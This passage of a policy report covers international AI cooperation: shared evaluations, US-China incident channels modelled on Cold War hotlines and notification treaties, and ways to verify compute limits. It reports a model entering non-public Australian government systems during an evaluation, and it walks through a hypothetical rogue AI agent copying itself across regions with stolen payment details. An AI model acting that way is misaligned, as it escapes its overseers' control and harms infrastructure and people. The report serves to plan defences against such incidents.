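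The network nearly broke down over who profited from it. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than anywhere else. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it expected that Indonesians would not be able to afford the vaccine. Rich countries replied that withholding samples endangered everyone. Both sides were right, and the negotiations took four years.

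Under the 2011 settlement, companies that receive the samples must offer something in return, such as a share of their vaccine production in a pandemic. Manufacturers also pay about half of the network's running costs. The settlement covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. When WHO members adopted a broader pandemic treaty in 2025, they postponed deciding what companies must give in return for samples to a later annex.

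AI testing could run into a similar dispute. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third joint exercise, and its staff graded the Kiswahili answers. The companies best placed to use such work are mostly American and Chinese, and they can sell the improved models back to Kenya. So far nobody has objected, because the contributions are small and the prompts from the second exercise are public. If regular monitoring came to depend on reports and test data from dozens of countries, those countries could reasonably ask for early access to the findings, or for compute to run their own tests. The terms would be easier to settle before anyone withdraws.

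### What a shared test gives away

Defence officials have good reason to distrust shared evaluations. A weapons programme can use a test of dangerous abilities to measure its progress, and rivals can learn from the scores what the other side's models can do. Bucknall and colleagues accept both points, which is partly why they rank evaluation as a harder area for cooperation. Canada's institute recommends withholding test questions about weapons and hacking, though it argues for as much openness as possible elsewhere.

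Two regions can avoid most of this by comparing their laboratories instead of their secret models. Anyone could download Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so the institutes that tested them revealed nothing about their own countries' unreleased systems. American and Chinese laboratories could likewise run harmless tests of reading, mathematics or bias on one open model from each country. If the Chinese laboratory scored these models six points lower on average than the American laboratory did, and later reported 72 for a secret model on a similar test, the Americans could treat that score as roughly 78.

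The correction works only if the gap stays the same from one model to the next, and the temperature results suggest that it may not. The gap on harmless tests may also be a poor guide to the gap on dangerous ones. The harder problem is that a laboratory can lower a score by putting less effort into the test. In the first joint test, simpler instructions alone probably accounted for much of the nine-point difference in reading. A government could put less effort into testing its own models than the open ones, and its rival would need some access to the models themselves to notice.

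## Warning channels and response to incidents that cross borders

An AI incident may leave governments only hours to respond, and it may do harm far from where it began. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An Australian official watching the intrusion could not have told from the traffic alone whether it came from a test that had gone wrong or from a spy.

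Allies such as Australia and the United States could clear up a cross-border incident with a phone call, but rivals may not be able to. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A warning channel, a standing line that governments use to alert each other to incidents, is meant to prevent that mistake. The term covers several arrangements with different purposes.

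| Arrangement | Problem it solves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' hotline** | Two governments misjudge each other's intentions in a crisis | Leaders cannot trace or stop a program themselves |
| **Duty to notify** | A government that knows of a danger keeps quiet | Nobody has to act on the notice |
| **Directory of technical contacts** | An engineer who finds a fault does not know whom to call abroad | The person at the other end may not answer |
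| **Joint response team** | Several countries have to act together or in the right order | Members need legal powers at home and some practice with each other |

A region could have any one of these without the others. The United States and China have agreed to build a channel but have not announced which of these jobs it will do.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised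 channel for managing risk. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the gap in talks remarkable given the growing number of incidents. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Less than a week after the proposal, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel.

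The American and Chinese announcements differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, which comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

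| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Purpose of the channel** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's list of eight understandings does not include this agreement. The Trump administration uses the term as a synonym for AI, so the difference is probably harmless for now. It could matter later if an official tried to avoid reporting a failure by arguing that an ordinary model was not "super intelligence". Defining an incident by its effects would avoid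 this argument.

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the United States and China would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected them to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), the state news agency's account of the speech, mentions the dialogue on "artificial intelligence" but not the alert channel.

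A week after the speech, neither government had published what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side must do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had pointed out the first of these gaps in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited by EconoTimes, thinks that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical fault as an attack. A Tsinghua scholar, summarised in the newsletter AI Safety China, has the same worry and recommends joint or parallel exercises based on imagined incidents. An exercise would be an easy way to find the gaps, since the players would need to know within minutes whom to call.

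It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent described an understanding on military AI decisions, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention a dialogue round or the channel. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate round or any result from one. They may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

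As of early December, the channel has been promised but has no known operator. The Treasury leads on the American side, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September talks within consultations on trade. This arrangement gives the channel the attention of senior officials but ties it to trade, the least stable part of the relationship.

### Lines between military rivals

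During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Moscow and Washington agreed on a direct line the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. The line, nicknamed the "red telephone", carried text by teleprinter because speech encourages hasty answers and interpreters make mistakes. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Each also supplied the coding tapes for its own messages through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret ciphers. Operators tested the line every hour with harmless texts, including passages from literature.

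The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier where the aircraft were going and why. The Soviets could see the aircraft anyway, so the message revealed little, and it spared them from guessing the aircraft's purpose, which could have been dangerous.

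A hotline between leaders is too slow and too formal for routine incidents. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 let the two navies handle such problems themselves. It banned mock attacks on each other's ships, set signals for manoeuvres, and routed complaints through naval attachés. Officers from both sides met privately every year to review recent incidents. Diplomats call such an agreement a confidence-building measure, a modest arrangement that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. The navies kept to the agreement after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, partly because sailors on both sides faced the same danger and partly because it did not limit how many ships either side could have.

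In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which made notification routine. Duty staff in Washington and Moscow exchange notices in fixed formats, for example before test launches of long-range missiles. On 21 November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Russia used this link to tell the United States about half an hour in advance that it would fire a new type of missile. The notice did not protect the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, which the missile hit, but it made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

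China has a worse record of answering calls in a crisis. It has had a leaders' line with the United States since 1998 and a military one since 2008. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador telephoned for hours before any senior official would speak to him. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Chinese strategists have also argued that a reliable crisis line is like a seat belt for a reckless driver, because it lets American forces operate closer to China with less fear of the consequences.

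Another cause of the silence is probably that officials are afraid to speak before their leaders have settled on a position. A new phone line would not change this. An AI channel would need a duty officer with standing permission to acknowledge messages and pass on technical facts while the leaders are still deciding what to say.

### Notification treaties and emergency teams

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could affect their safety, and to name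 a contact to receive such notices.

Governments wrote the treaty quickly because a disaster had frightened them, but each state still decides for itself whether an accident is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and the treaty gave nobody the power to investigate.

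The WHO's International Health Regulations of 2005 address this weakness in two ways. They replace a vague threshold with four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A country that answers yes to any two must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask the country to confirm them. On 1 January 2020 it asked China about online reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and China answered on 3 January. That was later than the rules allow, but in 2002 and 2003 China had hidden the SARS outbreak for months.

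The same method would suit AI. A region could have to report an incident if at least two of these conditions were true: it could cause serious harm, its developer cannot explain it, it could reach systems in another region, or another region could mistake it for an attack. The last condition would make some harmless failures reportable, including perhaps the one in Australia. That is reasonable, because giving a short explanation is a much smaller burden than dealing with the results of a wrong guess.

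Computer engineers built their own system with less help from diplomats. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled several thousand computers on the early internet, and the United States set up the first computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University that month. Many countries now have such teams. In 2009 some of these engineers formed a group to fight the Conficker worm, which generated tens of thousands of possible web addresses a day through which it could receive instructions. The group included Microsoft, ICANN and China's domain name registry, and it persuaded registries in more than a hundred countries and territories to block the addresses in advance. This blocked most of the worm's instructions, but millions of computers stayed infected because the group had no power to clean them.

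Technical ties can break too. FIRST, the worldwide association of these emergency teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. In May 2024, the UN opened a directory that does not require membership of such an association. Governments can list one diplomatic and one technical contact for cyber incidents, and more than a hundred have done so. UN staff regularly send test messages that each contact is asked to answer, so they can see who has changed jobs or stopped reading the mailbox. Governments could add an AI contact to this directory without creating a new institution.

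### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent is copying itself across data centres in regions A, B and C. It runs on an open-weight model from B that an unknown person has altered. No registry has issued it an identity, and it rents machines with stolen payment details. It starts with 30 copies, and the number doubles every four hours until the regions act together.

At hour 0, a cloud company in A notices the fraudulent accounts and finds that they are sending files to machines in B and C. Companies do most AI development, so they are likely to see an incident first, and they may hesitate to report it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers up to five days to report a serious security breach. In theory, this agent could double thirty times in five days, though it would run out of machines much sooner. In this scenario, the company calls A's emergency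 team within the hour.

At hour 2, A's team sends an alert to its counterparts in B and C. It contains:

- a digital fingerprint of the altered model file and a description of how the agent rents machines, so that others can search for it;
- the network addresses of known copies, with times on a common clock;
- what A has done so far and intends to do next;
- what A does not know, including where the agent came from;
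- a request to save each machine's memory before switching it off, and to reply by hour 4.

A signs the alert with a cryptographic key. B and C check the signature against a matching key that A's embassy delivered months earlier, much as the superpowers delivered their coding tapes. They then call the number in the directory, ignoring any number in the message, because a capable agent could write a false alert or imitate an official's voice. The signature shows only which office sent the alert, so B has to search its own data centres to find out whether the alert is true.

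At hour 4 there are 60 copies. B's duty officer acknowledges the alert, and her team finds 20 of them, one in a building that also serves B's navy. Some of her colleagues are suspicious and wonder how A knew an address so close to a military system. Others don't want to reply, because A will learn from the answer how well B can search its own networks. They compromise by sending the number of copies without their locations.

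At hour 6, A prepares to block traffic from 200 addresses in B. Without warning, engineers in B might suspect a cyberattack or a new sanction when connections fail. So A's government uses the incident channel to announce which addresses it will block, when the block will start, and that it will last 24 hours. Like Johnson's message in 1967, the announcement explains a move the other side will see anyway.

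C has still not answered at hour 8, when there are 120 copies. Its listed contact left the job in spring, and it is three in the morning there. The infected data centre in C belongs to a company headquartered in A. The company can switch off the machines under its contracts, C's government can order it to, and A's government could probably put pressure on it. If A pressed the company without asking C, it would stop some copies sooner, but it would also show every other host country that A can shut down machines on their soil. A tracks down a deputy in C, who agrees to the shutdown at hour 12. By then there are 240 copies, twice as many to shut down as at hour 8. C could have avoided the delay by agreeing in advance that operators may isolate any machine that matches a confirmed fingerprint.

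Also at hour 12, the agent probes an electricity company in B, and one of B's generals tells the leadership that the agent is A's weapon. The leaders now need their hotline for the first time in the incident. A's leader writes that A did not release the agent, that it is also running in A's data centres, and that A's forces are not on alert. B cannot verify the first statement, but it can check the second against the logs that the technical teams have exchanged, and its intelligence services can look for signs that A's forces are on alert. A's early warning also supports its denial, because an attacker would be unlikely to hand over the means of finding its own weapon. The general can reply that A may have chosen a fingerprint that finds only some of the copies, so B should also search for machines that behave like those it does find.

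By hour 16 there are 480 copies, and the three technical teams agree on a minute at which to switch them off. If one region acted alone, it would suffer the outage, and the surviving copies elsewhere would soon rent new machines there. The shutdown is therefore a small stag hunt, in which each region should act only if it expects the others to act too. Suppose the teams catch 95% of the copies. The remaining 24 could grow back to 480 in about 17 hours, so the teams need to plan a second sweep before they declare the first a success. Investigators can look for the culprit later in the saved memory. If the first alert had needed to name a suspect, it might still be held up while A's lawyers and diplomats debated the wording.

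### Why a government might stay silent or ignore a warning

A government that reports an incident admits a failure and may also reveal how closely it watches a rival's networks. The Soviet government hid the Chernobyl accident for about two days, until Swedish radiation measurements made it look dishonest as well as careless. But concealment works better when nobody else can detect the event, as when a company catches an AI agent inside its own laboratory. Honest reporting can also bring penalties. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

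Limiting what a warning contains reduces the risk of revealing sensitive details. In the scenario, B could help without giving locations, and A never had to explain how its company detected the fraud. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. To reduce the risk that a report will be used against its sender, receivers need to make a promise, for instance that they will not use a prompt report as grounds for new trade restrictions for 90 days, though they could still block the dangerous traffic. Even with such a promise, governments will probably under-report the failures that only they can see, and a channel will be most reliable for incidents that have already crossed a border.

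A rival could also use the channel to deceive. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister assured President Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive, when Kennedy already had photographs of the missile sites. A false alert about AI might trick a region into shutting down useful data centres, and a false denial might give an attacker more time. The risk of deception is a good reason to send facts that the receiver can test and to ask for small, reversible steps. B loses little by searching for a fingerprint, but would be foolish to close a data centre on A's word alone. Regular traffic also helps, because a team that has received fifty accurate notices has some basis for judging the next one, and a sender that lies once risks having all its later warnings doubted.

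Too much suspicion can do as much harm as too little. Vladimir Putin thanked Trump in 2017 and again in 2019 for American intelligence that had helped Russia prevent terrorist attacks in St Petersburg. In March 2024 American officials warned of a planned attack in Moscow, and Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. The war in Ukraine had made it easy for Putin to disbelieve the warning, despite the two countries' record of useful ones.

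Political quarrels are the hardest problem, because they can stop a channel when the two sides need it most. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Channels in routine use can fail too. North and South Korea tested their lines twice a day until April 2023, when the North stopped answering. But some lines survive. The military operations chiefs of India and Pakistan, whose offices normally talk every week, used their hotline to arrange a ceasefire on 10 May 2025 after four days of fighting.

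Soldiers or technicians ran all the lines that survived, for a narrow purpose that both sides valued for its own sake. If Beijing still regards the AI dialogue mainly as a sign of good relations, as Geopolitechs thinks it did in 2024, it may suspend the incident channel to show displeasure. The two governments could guard against this by giving the channel to permanent technical offices and keeping it out of the trade talks. The planned agreement on military crisis communication, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced alongside the AI channel, should also stay separate from that channel, so that a quarrel over Taiwan does not close both.

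A warning can be useful even if nobody replies. B's engineers can search for a fingerprint even if their government is not talking to A's, and A can state in its first message what it will do if it hears nothing by a given hour. A third country can also carry the message. In January 2020, hours after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington sent Tehran a message through the Swiss embassy, which has represented American interests there since 1980. Switzerland or Singapore could similarly hold the keys and contact lists for an AI channel, though passing messages through an intermediary would take up some of the time the channel is meant to save.

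## Mutual limits and how rivals could check them

Governments use a warning channel after something has gone wrong. They could also agree in advance not to build or use certain AI systems, but each would then worry that its rival was secretly breaking the agreement. How much an agreement eases that worry depends largely on how much autonomy each side gives up.

A government gives up the least by making a declaration. It announces what it will or won't do, nobody checks, and a later government can reinterpret the words. With a confidence-building measure, such as notice of a missile launch, a government gives up some secrecy but can still launch what it likes. It gives up the most with a verified limit, because it forgoes something it could have built and lets foreigners collect evidence that it hasn't built it. It also gets the most in return, because a government that can see its rival holding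 back has less reason to race just in case. This matters most when the caution-or-speed model is a stag hunt.

Rivals need a way to verify a limit even after they have signed a treaty. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and three years later the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them everywhere but had no inspections. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989.

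### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They also had tariffs, farm exports, Taiwan and oil shipments to discuss. Trump told NBC afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. But he added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

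Bessent was more specific the next day, but not entirely consistent. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Bessent then spoke again of a "major military operation", which suggests he meant the narrower rule. He didn't explain what counts as taking part either, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds takes part in some sense.

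The Chinese record confirms little of this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no guardrails and no rule on military decisions. It presents the remark as Xi's own appeal, but describes a planned programme for stabilising relations as agreed by both sides. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so its appearance in November is weak evidence of a new commitment.

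So far, only the US government has publicly described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI as a commitment by both sides. Beijing's account does not contradict Bessent's, and Chinese officials may have agreed to more than they published. But when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the commitment in their public accounts.

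### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a conference in Geneva decided to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to write a text but put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

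The convention works by consensus, so one government can weaken any text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, under the draft, the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The experts can still propose prohibitions, but Russia and the United States can each veto them again in 2028.

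Løvold concludes that states serious about a ban will have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997 by writing their own treaty without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 states joined, and the production and use of the mines fell sharply. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

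Even a binding rule on autonomous weapons would be very hard to check. An inspector can count drones, but a software update can let those drones strike without a human's approval. Inspectors might be able to learn who approved each strike from a command centre's logs, but few armed forces would let a rival read them. Governments may find it easier to verify a limit on training frontier models, because training requires a lot of equipment in one place.

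### Five ways to check a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the level above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies. Some existing models exceed that limit. To check the agreement, each side would have to find out where the other's chips are and what they are being used for.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | What it misses | What it exposes |
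|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting and locating chips** | Possible now, if governments allow it | Chips already sold or smuggled | Buyers, and the size of military clusters |
| **Inspecting data centres** | Power and network measurements possible now; secure checks inside chips not ready | Undeclared sites | Capacity, layout and security |
| **Proving what a computation was** | Research stage | Computations nobody declared | Model design or training data, depending on the method |
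| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Possible now, but easier in open societies | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Whatever the witness knows |
| **National intelligence** | In use | Small sites, and what chips are calculating | The accuser's own sources |

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of the options, therefore favours tracking chips from manufacture over searching for undeclared data centres.

 

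Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Rivals could monitor AI chips in a similar way. Inspectors at a chip factory could record serial numbers and later look for a random sample of the chips in data centres.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, the country has the equivalent of roughly two million H100s. An inventory that missed one in twenty would leave 100,000 unaccounted for. These could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40% of their peak speed. A run ten times as large would take them nearly ten months, so missing chips would weaken a low limit more than a high one. China would also have to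 declare the smuggled chips, which it probably wouldn't do unless Washington promised not to punish the buyers.

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could measure power, heat and the traffic between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions mostly work in small groups. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous monitoring of this kind. It would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that operators could serve a model but not train one. If inspectors still couldn't rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors can easily verify a shutdown, but a region could lose hospital and business services because the inspectors' methods were inadequate.

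The difference between training and ordinary use is also shrinking. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, which means much of the work looks like answering users. A chip that securely recorded its own work would help, but the 2025 survey put such chips at least two years away. Even if they arrive on time, data centres will need years to replace the chips they already have.

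Cryptography could let a developer prove what a computation was without handing over the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. In the method of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the check then has three steps:

1. The developer runs the model on a question and commits to every intermediate value in the calculation.
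2. The inspector picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input.
3. The developer reveals the numbers needed for that path, and the inspector checks that each value follows from the ones before it.

The inspector sees only a small part of the model but has to know how its parts connect, which the developer may consider secret. The method also assumes that the original commitment is correct. It covers a finished model's answers and not its training, so it would be more useful for confirming that a company is running the version regulators approved.

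*SEDULity* (2025), a system designed for blockchains, checks training. The developer divides the run into stages and saves the parameters at the start of each one, the random choices made during it, and a fingerprint of the result. Verifiers then repeat some stages, chosen at random, and compare fingerprints. If a developer had faked a tenth of the stages, repeating 29 randomly chosen stages would give a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. But the verifiers need the training data, which a company would be unlikely to give a rival. They could repeat the stages on a sealed computer that both sides had examined and that reported only whether the fingerprints matched. Its chips would have to closely match those used in the original run, because different types of chip round numbers slightly differently.

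Even a perfect proof of one run cannot rule out a second run on other chips, so inspectors would have to compare the chip time available at each site with the use its operator can explain. A site with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available in 90 days, and its operator should be able to explain nearly all of them. A gap of 50,000 chip-days would be less than 2% of what a 10²⁶ run needs, but about sixty such gaps would be enough for the whole run.

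People may notice violations that monitoring equipment doesn't detect. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. Some of them would presumably object to a secret treaty breach, although exposing an employer takes more courage than signing a letter. A Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. Witnesses can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented mobile weapons laboratories that the United States cited in its case for war in 2003. There will also be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about any one run.

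Intelligence agencies can check a rival's compliance without its permission. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. American satellites found a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws around 140 megawatts, so its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide from a satellite. Finding out what the chips are calculating would probably take a spy or a hacker. But a hacker who can confirm a secret training run may also be able to steal the model, and the country under surveillance could not tell which the hacker intended.

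None of these methods has to be perfect. If four of them each had a 50% chance of detecting a secret run, and they failed independently, a cheat would go undetected only about 6% of the time. In practice the failures would not be fully independent, since a well-hidden site with a small, loyal staff could defeat several methods at once.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find, seal containers and install cameras. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aim to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon. A similar deadline would suit AI inspections, because inspectors who discovered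 a month-long training run six weeks after it began could not stop it.

Nuclear safeguards have also had to protect industrial secrets. In the 1980s, several countries agreed on rules for inspecting centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but under conditions that protected the machines' design. Data centre operators could use similar rules to let inspectors read a power meter without studying the servers.

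The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, even though part of the work took place at a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. They checked only what Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments agreed on an additional protocol that gave inspectors wider access and let them take environmental samples. Traces of uranium in dust can reveal enrichment years after it has stopped. A finished AI training run leaves no such traces on the chips, and an operator can delete the logs.

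Models are also much harder to contain than plutonium. A government that hands over its plutonium needs years to make more, but one that deletes a forbidden model can keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could never confirm that every copy was gone. A limit on AI therefore has to work before training ends, and the theft of a single model could undo it.

Efficiency gains are an even greater difficulty, because the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the plutonium needed for a bomb is governed by physics and changes little. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 550 in five, fewer than the threshold in November's American chip rule. To keep banning the same abilities,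 governments would have to lower the limit every year and inspect ever smaller sites. A side that secretly found a better method would also know that the limit was out of date and have little reason to say so. A compute limit could therefore delay these abilities by a few years, but would work poorly as a permanent ban.

The politics are also harder than in the nuclear case, because in AI the United States and China would have to accept the closest inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include both countries, to accept IAEA safeguards. China has never let foreigners inspect its nuclear weapons.

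The network that monitors nuclear tests requires less of governments. It has more than 300 stations that pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton. Every member can receive the data and draw its own conclusions, so no central body has to accuse anyone. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but governments built the network anyway. They could likewise begin shared monitoring of AI data centres before agreeing on a limit.

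A training run is harder to detect from outside than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground. It produces little that outsiders can detect except heat and demand for electricity, so most sensors would need the host government's consent. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to police underground nuclear tests, so they banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect cheating from outside. A first AI limit could similarly cover only the largest clusters, which satellites can find.

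### When one company slows down alone

Companies can delay their own AI development without a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

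The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research.

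Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the practice continued while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

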